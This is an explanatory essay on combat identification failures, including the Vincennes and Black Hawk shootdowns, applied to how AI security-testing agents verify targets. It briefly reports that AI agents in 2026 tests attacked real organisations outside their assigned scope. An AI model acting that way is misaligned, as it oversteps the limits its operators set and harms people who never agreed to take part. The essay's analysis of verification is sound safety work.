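# Combat identification failures and friendly fire as lessons for how autonomous agents verify their targets

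## How a target is identified before anyone acts on it

Combat identification means establishing whether a detected object is friendly, neutral or hostile, well enough to decide whether to fire on it. One way it can fail is fratricide, or friendly fire, in which people attack their own or allied forces while meaning to hit an enemy. The problem predates radar and guided missiles, but they made it harder because a crew can now destroy an object much too far away to identify by sight. In a software version of the problem, AI agents in cybersecurity tests in 2026 attacked real organisations that were not their assigned targets.

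On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight at them. The battery sent a radio query of the kind that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal (2004) put it at less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor, each a sensor system's record of one detected object, giving its identifying number, position and classification.

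The crew had to settle three questions in that minute: whether the object was what it appeared to be or what they had been assigned (identity), whether it was hostile (status), and whether they were allowed to act on it now (authority). Target verification means checking all three, and a correct answer to one is not evidence about the others. The Patriot crew had authority, since it complied with the self-defence rules then in force, but it misidentified the object and so wrongly judged it hostile. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on air and missile threats also separates these decisions, listing identification, commitment and engagement as different authorities.

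### Cooperative evidence: asking the target

Some evidence comes from the target itself, which sends a signal or carries a mark that its own side can recognise. The main cooperative system is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transponder on a friendly craft replies to a radio query. Britain fielded an early version around the start of the Second World War. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) explains that the coastal radars of the time could detect approaching aircraft but not tell British ones from German ones.

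The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, part of a 1993 study for the US Congress, describes how an interrogator queries a transponder. The interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar, sends a pair of pulses at 1.03 gigahertz towards the object. The gap between the pulses indicates the mode of the query: 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2, and 8 for Mode 3, which civil air traffic control also uses. The transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz with two framing pulses 20.3 microseconds apart. Each of the twelve time slots between them either contains a pulse or is empty, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 different replies. The direction of the radar beam shows which aircraft replied.

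Anyone who knows this format can use it. An enemy who sends the question can make friendly aircraft reveal themselves, and an enemy who sends the right answer can pass as a friend. Mode 4 grew out of a programme that began in 1954 to prevent this with encryption. Its query carries up to 32 pulses of encrypted data, and a transponder ignores any query that fails the check. An enemy can still record a valid query and retransmit it until the code changes. Mode 4 codes changed once a day. Codes in its successor, Mode 5, change every few seconds, according to European Security & Defence, so a recording quickly becomes useless.

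Flight International lists other reasons besides security for replacing Mode 4 with Mode 5: short range, interference from civil systems and "garble", the overlapping of replies from aircraft close together. Mode 5 transponders wait a random interval before replying, which makes overlaps less likely. The US military and NATO set a deadline of 30 June 2020 for replacing Mode 4, according to the Aviation Today article *Raytheon Preparing Military Aircraft IFF Mode 5 Mandate Next June* (2019).

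To help prevent fratricide, Mode 5 also lets the shooter send a "lethal interrogation" just before releasing a weapon. This last query draws a reply even from a transponder in standby. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a joint exercise in June 2013 in which neither Patriot nor the Navy's Aegis air-defence system fully used this feature, even though it was part of the standard.

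None of these modes can identify an enemy. A valid reply is good evidence of a friend, but an aircraft may fail to reply for many reasons. It may be a neutral without a military transponder, or jamming may have masked its reply. Its transponder may have failed without the crew's knowledge, as the British inquiry concluded had happened with the Tornado. The crew may also have switched it off. Experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done this over Vietnam on entering enemy airspace, because they feared that a query, even a friendly one, would trigger the transponder and give them away.

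How strongly a missing IFF reply suggests an enemy also depends on whose aircraft are in the area. When one side has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably one of its own, and a missing reply does little to change that. IFF therefore sorts tracks into friends and unknowns, and another method is needed to identify the enemies among the unknowns.

### Non-cooperative and procedural evidence

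A target can be identified by its signature, meaning whatever an observer can measure without the target's help. Sight is the oldest method, but it is unreliable at speed or distance. A Soviet-built Su-27 fighter seen head-on, for example, resembles a US Navy F-14. Radar provides more information, because the spinning blades inside a jet engine shift the frequency of the returning waves in a pattern characteristic of that engine. This works well for telling a fighter from a transport, but it identifies the engine rather than the aircraft, and the Boeing 757 airliner shares an engine with the C-17 military transport. High-resolution radar, still in development in 1993, was meant to pick out the shape of the airframe by using pulses a few billionths of a second long, but it would need a catalogue of every potentially hostile aircraft from every angle. Another kind of signature is the flight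 profile, which consists of speed, height and direction of flight. The Patriot's computer relied on it when it labelled a descending Tornado as a missile.

Even a perfect measurement of a target's type may not show which side the target is on. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq flew some of the same French aircraft as France, and Syrian forces on the American side had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, so a gunner could identify a tank correctly without knowing whose it was.

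Procedural evidence comes from knowing where aircraft should be and where they came from. Air forces agree flight plans and corridors in advance. A missile unit may have a strip of airspace that friendly aircraft enter only through undefended corridors, so anything else in the strip counts as hostile. The corridors have to move often, because an enemy who watches the traffic will find them. An airborne radar can also follow an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield, which is strong evidence that it is hostile until it passes behind a mountain or close to another plane. When a separate echo reappears, the operator no longer knows which aircraft it belongs to.

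Identifying a vehicle by its position depends on navigation and communication. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* mentions American armoured personnel carriers that got lost in 1991 and were mistaken for Iraqi vehicles by other US troops because they cut across the general line of advance. The troops' inference was sensible on the assumption that friendly units were where the plan put them, but that was no longer true.

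Procedure probably matters more than the word "misidentification" suggests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993) reproduces a US Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire fratricides in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Poor coordination accounted for 45 percent and target misidentification for 26 percent. The categories must overlap in practice, since a shooter who knew where every friend was would have little need to recognise one. A computer simulation of land combat supports this, because fratricide disappeared when the simulated forces had either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect IFF. Either kind of evidence can stop the series of mistakes that leads to fratricide if it reaches the shooter in time.

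### Two errors, and the rules that choose between them

Evidence is never perfect, so an operator can make two kinds of error. A false hostile is a friendly, neutral or unrelated object that someone judges to be a valid target. A missed hostile is a real threat that someone judges to be friendly or harmless. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. For example, a crew that requires more proof before firing will spare more friends but also let more attackers through.

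The Office of Technology Assessment plots total losses against the strictness of identification precautions. As the precautions get stricter, deaths from friendly fire fall and deaths from enemy fire rise, and the total is lowest somewhere in the middle. In a disputed case from the 1991 war, critics alleged that overly strict identification requirements had let an Iraqi fighter escape and that it later shot down an American jet. The Pentagon was uncertain but believed that a surface-to-air missile was responsible.

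Better evidence can weaken the trade-off between shooting at friendly targets and missing threats. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an infantry experiment in which an identification device was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. The device's reliability significantly affected how often soldiers shot at friendly targets but had no significant effect on how many threats they missed. This is one experiment with rifles, and the finding on missed threats is a null result. Still, it is consistent with the idea that moving the threshold for firing reduces one error but increases the other, and that this happens much less when people learn more about the target.

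Armed forces set that threshold through rules of engagement, the orders that specify when force may be used and against what. The US Army's *FM 3-01.44* (2022), a manual on short-range air defence, defines two settings. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, units may fire only on targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire on anything not positively identified as friendly. An aircraft with a dead transponder and no other identification may therefore be fired on under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

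The right default for an unidentified target depends on what is being defended. An aircraft carrier is a single asset of enormous value, and one attacker that gets through can disable it, so in wartime the US Navy has treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat. Fighters that defend a wide area have other defences behind them, so a missed hostile does less harm, and they hold fire until they have positive evidence that the target is an enemy. The default also determines which evidence is useful. A carrier's defenders already treat unknown aircraft as hostile and need a reliable way to recognise friends, while a fighter pilot defending a wide area needs a way to recognise enemies.

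Ground troops tend towards the carrier's rule, since the tank that fires first usually survives. Fear also changes their threshold. In US tank exercises, the fratricide rate falls as the range shortens but rises again at very short range, in the confusion of a close fight. Air-defence crews that have just come under attack in an exercise are much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, even though they have no orders to do so.

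Rules of engagement cover authority as well as status. In US air defence, the area air defence commander for the whole theatre normally holds the right to approve an engagement and can delegate it as far down as the leader of a single team. A unit that loses all contact with headquarters switches to autonomous operation and decides for itself under the last rules it received. It then has more authority but less evidence, because it received the wider air picture over the links it has lost.

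### The scale of the problem in 1991

The 1991 Gulf War brought these questions to public attention. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment took this figure from an August 1991 Pentagon release, and *Combat Identification Systems* (2001), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, repeats it. According to the Deseret News report *Friendly Fire Killed 35 of 148 Americans in Gulf*, 24 died in ground-to-ground engagements, 11 died in attacks from the air, and another 72 were wounded. Garamone (1999), *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, gives a lower figure of 17 percent because it counts killed and wounded together.

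The Pentagon raised its estimate of Americans killed by friendly fire in the Gulf War from 11 to 35, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Friendly Fire' Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*. The number rose because investigators tested wrecks for chemical traces of American munitions. Only US tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a detectable residue on whatever they hit. No such test was available for earlier wars. The 2 percent friendly-fire rate that military writers had long quoted for those wars was almost certainly too low, because the rate is 12 percent or more where good records exist for the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam.

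The friendly-fire share of deaths also depends on how many people died from other causes. Enemy action killed very few Americans in 1991, which inflates the share. The same 35 deaths equal well under 1 percent of the 20,000 or more enemy dead. For the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better "Blue Force" Tracking* gives a preliminary friendly-fire share of 11 percent of 115 US battle deaths.

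### What takes the place of a track in a network

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little or no human input between steps. In security testing it might scan a network, read the results, choose a machine and try to break in. This is legitimate only within the scope, the list of systems that the tester, human or AI, has permission to touch. Many tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must obtain a hidden piece of data (the flag) from a designated target.

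The agent identifies a target by an address, a domain name or an account rather than a radar track, and each can mislead. An internet address is a number that directs traffic to a machine, but its owner can reassign it, and many unrelated sites can share it. A domain name is a readable label that leads to an address, and two organisations can have nearly the same one. An account shows which permissions someone holds on a system, but not who owns the system.

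*Towards a Research Agenda for Cyber Friendly Fire* (Greitzer, Clements and colleagues, 2009) defines cyber friendly fire as deliberate action, in attack or defence, that ends up harming friendly systems. It describes how defenders who block an address too high in the hierarchy cut off innocent sites that depend on it. When an agent breaks into a stranger's server, the broader term "false hostile" fits better, since the victim may be on nobody's side.

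The same questions apply to the agent. The question of identity is whether the machine at this address is the one the organisers set up, and the question of status is whether it is in scope. The question of authority is whether the agent may take this particular step now, since permission to scan a server does not necessarily include permission to delete its data. A scope resembles a "weapons tight" order because anything not listed is off limits. The lack of an identifying signal is as ambiguous for the agent as it is in air combat, because a real company's server carries no label saying it is unrelated to the exercise.

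Attacking the wrong target is much worse than passing over a valid one, because it harms people who never agreed to take part, while a missed target only means a failed exercise. An agent should therefore leave unknown targets alone, as the fighter pilot does over a wide area. But a capture-the-flag exercise that scores only the flag penalizes the agent for missing a valid target and not for attacking the wrong one.

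## Iran Air Flight 655, 1988: a climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Because the dead were civilians, this was a false hostile rather than fratricide. The case is valuable for studying target verification because the ship's Aegis air-defence system recorded its sensor readings and most of its operators' button presses, which investigators could compare with what the crew said. But nobody recorded the crew's internal voice circuits, as Roberts (1992) notes in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, so what crew members said to one another is known mainly from their later testimony.

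### The seven minutes before the missiles hit

The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), from an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. The warships' rules of engagement allowed them to fire first at anyone who showed hostile intent. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport its air force shared with airlines, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

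That morning an Iranian gunboat fired towards the Vincennes's helicopter. At 06:43 Greenwich time the cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on a group of gunboats. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late, and its normal route took it straight towards the fight. Aegis detected it at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018) attributes this partly to the late departure, a time-zone difference and the darkness of the control room.

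From 06:49 the crew broadcast warnings on two distress frequencies, one military and one international, and got no answer. The warnings gave the aircraft's course and speed but not its transponder code, from which the pilot could have known that the ship meant his aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international frequency, because he was busy with air traffic controllers during the climb. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, found that only one warning was coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. Another frigate, USS Sides, sent that warning 40 seconds before the launch, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. The pilot's silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility, much like a missing IFF reply.

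At 06:50 the identification supervisor, who queried aircraft by IFF, announced a reply with the code 1100 in Mode 2, a military mode. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One of the ship's two main guns jammed in the same minute. The ship turned at 30 knots to aim the other, so sharply that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

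A minute later the crew told the task force commander in Bahrain that they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, provided they warned it first, but he had no data link to check the identification. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

Rogers did not fire when the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark. Over the last few miles, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the rest of the team, repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. Rogers gave the order to fire at 06:54:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship.

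### What the recording showed

By mid-afternoon the task force knew that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai, but the ship's detailed report at 16:30 still described a descending F-14. The Department of Defense inquiry reproduces both this report and the Aegis data.

| | Aegis recording around launch | Ship's report that afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
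| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | 211 degrees | 185 degrees |
| IFF reply | Mode 3, code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100, and Mode 3, code 6675 |

The recording is far more reliable than the crew's version. The ship's radar and the airliner's transponder gave separate altitude readings, and both rose steadily until the missiles hit. Sailors on the Sides also saw the aircraft climbing, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode 2 equipment. But the first public account followed the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor.

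The crew's two main errors began at different times and so probably had different causes. The Mode 2 report came at 06:50, while the altitudes Rogers heard were correct until about 06:53, when the aircraft was 15 miles away.

### A reply from the airfield

Fogarty's inquiry traced the Mode 2 report to how the identification supervisor used his console. To query an aircraft by hand, he selected its symbol on the screen. The console then displayed replies from a limited band of distance, called the range gate, around that position. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so he had to keep moving it.

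He selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew several miles towards the ship in that time, but the gate stayed near the airfield. Layers of air above the sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could reach the ship. The console would have shown that reply as if it belonged to the selected track.

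Evidence against the F-14 identification was available almost at once. Aegis also queried aircraft automatically and attached their replies to tracks, and it received only the Mode 3 code from Flight 655. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again after the Mode 2 report and got only Mode 3, but nobody removed the F-14 label.

The official finding is that the supervisor attached the reply to the wrong aircraft, but the source of the reply is an inference. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody could verify the source, though he found the airfield explanation plausible.

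Crowe argued that the mistake was not critical. Without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Iranian fighters that threatened American ships in April had sent no IFF reply, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode 3. His point about the limits of IFF is reasonable, but it also means that no IFF reply could have cleared the airliner.

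### A reused track number

The inquiry could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the recording. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis based partly on interviews with Rogers, Dotterway (1992) proposed that the crew had looked up the wrong aircraft.

Ships in the Gulf shared their tracks over a radio data link, and all of them were supposed to use the same number for each aircraft. The Vincennes first used 4474 for Flight 655, while the Sides entered it as 4131. The Aegis software matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. The crew of another American ship, USS Spruance, then happened to give 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. When a British ship joined the link, the jet's track appeared in the Vincennes's system under the airliner's old number.

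As Flight 655 approached the 20-mile mark, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" By his account, an operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the aircraft's symbol on the screen. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. This was true of the A-6, but he was asking about the airliner.

The official timeline supports part of this explanation. At 06:52 an operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds, and the recording shows an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Fogarty nevertheless ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the link because track number 4131 had never belonged to two aircraft at once. That does not rule out the reuse of 4474. Roberts reports that Rogers maintained he had briefed Fogarty's team on the data, but the team's report does not include the explanation.

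Dotterway's case also has weaknesses. The five-second entry gives a height but doesn't show a descent, and the evidence for the descent is Rogers's account. Anyone who called up the A-6 would have seen its distance on the same display. The system also dropped track number 4474 forty seconds later, whereas several operators recalled altitudes of 6,000 to 8,000 feet at about the moment of firing. Dotterway found that most recollections matched the recording until 06:52 and then diverged from it. Confusion with the A-6 could explain this, but so could rising stress as the aircraft came closer. The reused number may explain an early report of a descent better than it explains the later ones. Cox, writing as the director of the Navy's history office, presents the track-number confusion as fact, but it comes from later analysis, not from the inquiry's findings.

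### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty's own explanation was mainly psychological and drew heavily on the conclusions of a Navy medical team he had called in. He thought the tactical information coordinator became convinced that the track was an F-14 and then unconsciously distorted the data to fit "a preconceived scenario", a process the report calls "scenario fulfillment". The coordinator also thought the officer in charge of the ship's air-defence team was inexperienced and weak, and began to take the lead himself. By the end he was shouting his reports over a voice circuit that many stations shared.

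Crist pointed out that the coordinator's own display would have shown the altitude increasing. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had a similar display in front of him but passed the reports on without looking at it. He testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Crist issued him a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense ordered withdrawn.

Rogers rejected the psychological explanation. In his memoir, quoted by Roberts, he cites the medical team's own report, which called it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays would share the same distortion. The objection is strong only if they reached their conclusions separately. Crowe noted that three others had supported the coordinator, but that it was unclear whether they had done so independently. They could all hear the same reports, so one person's mistake could have influenced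 what the others remembered.

Some of the discrepancy may have more ordinary causes. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator might have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two on his display.

The official wording was that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". Roberts describes how later readers treated this as more certain. In October 1988 five psychologists, relying on the report and its endorsements, told Congress that failures of judgement under stress had clearly contributed. Congress then funded a research programme on decisions under stress, and its studies used the Vincennes as an example.

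Expectation also affected how people interpreted undisputed facts. The aircraft gave off no fighter radar signals, which the Vincennes crew saw as consistent with an F-14 flying with its radar off. On the Sides, Commander David Carlson took the lack of signals, the climb and the modest speed as evidence that the aircraft was no threat. Some of his crew recognised the transponder code as a civilian flight's, but he did not hear of it in time. He assumed that the more advanced cruiser had better information, and later said he should have pushed for a re-evaluation. His judgement was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

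### What the inquiry left out

Carlson's account is central to the U.S. Naval Institute article's criticism of the inquiry. The Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters at about 06:40, which the public version of the report omitted. The gunboats turned towards it only at 06:42, a minute after Rogers received permission to fire on them. The helicopter pilot testified that he flew within two to three miles of the boats, although he had orders to stay four miles away.

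Crowe listed the gunfight among the problems that Rogers could not control, and considered it a good reason to suspect that the aircraft was coming to join in. But if Rogers went looking for the fight, he helped create both the pressure on his crew and the expectation of an air attack.

Rogers replied that he had gone north to bring the helicopter back under the ship's protection, and that his training had taught him to ask permission before firing. A 1992 *Newsweek* investigation accused the Navy of a cover-up. Cox acknowledges that the Navy withheld the ship's position from the public and that Crowe later admitted he had wrongly placed it in international waters. But he considers Fogarty's account of the events accurate. In a 1989 resolution, reprinted in *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), ICAO's governing council attributed the shootdown to "events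 and errors in identification of the aircraft". Iran still regards the shootdown as deliberate.

### Wrong pointers and wrong expectations

The senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe doubted that the reported descent had settled the decision to fire, while Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

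Two failures produced those reports. In the first, an identifier came to refer to something other than the airliner. The range gate stayed at the airfield after the airliner had left, and, if Dotterway is right, the number 4474 passed to a Navy jet. An operator could read such data correctly and still be wrong about the target. As a technical fix, Fogarty recommended making the gate follow the selected track.

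In the other failure, people distorted evidence to fit what they expected. The coordinator's display already showed the right aircraft climbing, so a better pointer would not have corrected him. To catch his error, someone else had to read the altitude before repeating his report. This was harder than it should have been for Rogers because his large screen did not show altitudes, and Fogarty recommended adding them.

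## Two Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear and the helicopters posed no threat to the fighters. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, the pilots were not in a battle, and they had several more ways to identify the aircraft.

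All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees after the 1991 Gulf War. American, British, French and Turkish air forces kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. An AWACS, a radar plane whose crew tracked and directed the operation's aircraft, flew over Turkey just north of the zone. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress of the Air Force investigation, examines most of the safeguards that should have protected the helicopters.

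### A schedule without times

Each day's flight schedule, the Air Tasking Order, listed flying times and IFF codes. For the Black Hawks it gave "as required" instead of times, because their missions changed with daily needs. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents* that the Army's weekly helicopter schedules lacked the detail Air Force planners needed, and its daily updates arrived too late for the next day's order. Nobody from the helicopter unit had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

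The operation's F-16 squadron had the helicopters' flight times. Its leader had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. F-15s did not fly such missions, and their squadron's leader made no similar effort. Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, the operation's American commander, also flew F-16s. He saw the helicopter times at that squadron's briefings and assumed that every squadron received them.

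A written rule made the gap more dangerous. It required fighters to search the zone with radar before any other allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawks had an official exemption because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters entered about an hour before the F-15s, although the rule as the pilots knew it meant that no friendly aircraft could already be there.

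### The crew that had the answer

The AWACS crew knew about the helicopters. The Black Hawks checked in on entering the zone, and a surveillance officer labelled their track. The helicopters landed at Zakhu and reported half an hour later that they were leaving for Irbil, deep inside the zone. They gave the destination by its code name, which the controller handling them did not recognise or look up. He thought they would stay near the border.

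This man was the en route controller, responsible for aircraft on their way to and from the zone. A second controller directed aircraft inside the zone, but the first never handed the helicopters over to him. Leveson and colleagues think AWACS crews had stopped handing over helicopters because most flights barely crossed the border and two handovers seemed a waste of effort. The second controller therefore did not know that the Black Hawks were in his area.

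As the F-15s arrived, mountains hid the helicopters from the AWACS radar. The computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and direction, but the H that marked it as a helicopter separated from the track. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the controllers, to ask about the stray H. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. He later testified that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed. Commanders on the ground were watching the same picture, so the crew removed the symbol to avoid misleading them. That left the crew with no visual reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

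Two minutes after entering, the lead F-15 pilot reported a slow, low radar contact, and the AWACS crew replied that they had nothing there. When he reported it again, the en route controller confirmed a radar return there but did not suggest that it might be friendly. Yet the AWACS tape shows that the helicopters' transponders had been answering the plane's IFF queries. The replies began about seven minutes before the shootdown, grew more frequent, and then were continuous for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen to tell apart. The Air Force investigators found no evidence that any of the four officers with access to these replies noticed them.

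The crew were working together for the first time. They had trained in one simulator session instead of the required two, and some members had missed it. The mission crew commander had flown once in three months and was not currently qualified. Two experienced staff were aboard to help newcomers with local procedures, but one was on a break in the galley and the other was in the rest area, where he read and napped.

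### Radios and transponders

The helicopter and fighter pilots could not hear each other. The Black Hawks stayed on the en route radio frequency, while the F-15s switched to the one for the zone. Pilkington testified that his staff had told him the helicopters did this for safety, since the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The F-15 pilots had orders to turn off the anti-jamming mode when talking to listed aircraft, but the list omitted Black Hawks, so a shared frequency would not have been enough. Leveson and colleagues also cite testimony that six months earlier, helicopter pilots had asked for a way to talk to the fighters after fighters repeatedly locked their radars onto them.

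The lead pilot then queried the contact by IFF. In Mode 1, the general identification signal, friendly aircraft used code 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it. The Black Hawks were still sending 42. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used 42 inside the zone and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

The general who led the Air Force investigation blamed this code for the missing Mode 1 reply. But an Air Force task force later found that, with the settings the lead pilot described, two of his queries should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code, and GAO agreed. The helicopters were also sending the correct Mode 2 codes. The operation's airspace order named Modes 2 and 4 as the main ways to recognise friends, but the lead pilot had briefed his wingman to use Modes 1 and 4.

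Nobody has explained why Mode 4, the encrypted check, failed. The lead pilot's first query got a friendly reply. On the day of the shootdown he described the reply as positive, but nine days later he testified that it had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in his equipment. Two more queries got no reply, and neither did one from the wingman.

The possible causes in the investigation's opinion, which GAO reprinted, include mountains in the way, overlapping replies from two helicopters close together, a wrong setting in both fighters, and wrongly loaded codes in both helicopters. The Army's commander in Europe objected that no evidence supported the last of these. Tests a few days later found that the wingman's equipment could not display Mode 4 signals from a test set, but laboratory analysis found no fault that would have affected its performance.

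The pilots gave more weight to the missing replies than to the friendly one, although the conflict between them was a good reason to slow down. Even a brief encrypted reply was substantial evidence that the aircraft was friendly, and mountains or overlapping signals could easily explain the silence afterwards.

### Three seconds of looking

The rules required the pilots to identify the aircraft by sight, and each made one pass. The leader, Captain Eric Wickson, told GAO that he looked for three to four seconds. He had stayed high as long as possible because he feared ground fire, the terrain and other aircraft. He concluded that the helicopters were Hinds, a Russian-made type that Iraq flew. The investigators later filmed a re-creation with an F-15 and a Black Hawk and concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings at the speeds, heights and distances they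 flew.

The fighter pilots' training made the mistake more likely. Neither had received recent, adequate practice in visual recognition. The Army had supplied training photographs of its helicopters taken from the ground, but a fighter pilot sees them from above. None showed a Black Hawk with extra fuel tanks on stub wings, as these two had, and those wings resembled the ones that carry a Hind's weapons. After the pass, Wickson compared what he had seen with silhouettes in a book he carried, but the book could not supply details he had missed.

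Wickson saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He assumed the aircraft were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he acknowledged to GAO that they could have been Syrian or Iranian Hinds.

### "Tally two"

Wickson asked his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. May had looked for two to three seconds from farther away and had not identified them. He answered "tally two". Wickson took this as confirmation, but May later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters.

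Investigators disagreed about how much May's reply mattered. The Air Force investigation and a later disciplinary inquiry concluded that it had reasonably led Wickson to believe that May had seen two Hinds. A military judge who examined the charges against May thought Wickson had probably announced the attack before May replied, and so had not waited for the second check. In the judge's view, this relieved May of the duty to make his own identification.

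May's check was weak even if Wickson waited for it. Two checks are independent if a mistake in one does not make the same mistake in the other more likely. May had received the same briefing as Wickson and shared his belief that no friendly helicopters were in the zone, and Wickson had already included the expected answer in his question. May was also the squadron's commander and an instructor, so Wickson, a captain, may have given extra weight to his failure to object. A more independent check would have required May to name the helicopter type before hearing Wickson's conclusion and allowed him to answer "I don't know".

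Wickson fired one missile at the rear helicopter after a last Mode 1 query drew no reply. May shot down the other on Wickson's instruction. May later told GAO that they should have made another pass, but he had been comfortable with the decision at the time.

### An officer waiting for a question

The Airborne Command Element, a senior officer aboard the AWACS, could have stopped the attack. The airspace order required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to him, or to the AWACS crew if he was unavailable. Officials told GAO that the order's purpose was to slow a possible engagement so that headquarters could check the facts. Wickson and May spoke to the controllers but did not report to this officer.

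He heard them say they were making a visual identification. He testified that he did not step in because he thought they had not yet committed to an attack, and he was considering whether the contact might be an Iraqi trap. Their speed surprised him, and he had expected them to state their intentions or ask for guidance.

This safeguard had worked about a week earlier. Another officer in the same role had ordered F-15 pilots to break off from an Iraqi aircraft because he had determined it was outside the no-fly zone. They ignored several calls before obeying, and that evening some of them asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of air operations then told the F-15 squadron's representative at a meeting that the officer's word was final. GAO could not establish whether May attended that meeting, but officials said the fighter pilots knew about the episode.

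The F-15 pilots had plenty of time to ask about the helicopters before firing. The mission director said the F-15s could have returned to Turkey, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. Pilkington suspected that the pilots rushed because of rivalry with F-16 pilots, since two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later and F-16s had made the operation's only previous kill by a fighter. This was the opinion of a commander whom the Air Force also faulted, but the F-15 squadron's operations officer agreed that the pilots had acted too hastily.

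Training in the rules of engagement was also inconsistent, and some crews had an oversimplified understanding of them. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall's 1993 statement that flights supporting UN peacekeeping had "not required special training programs".

### Why the checks failed together

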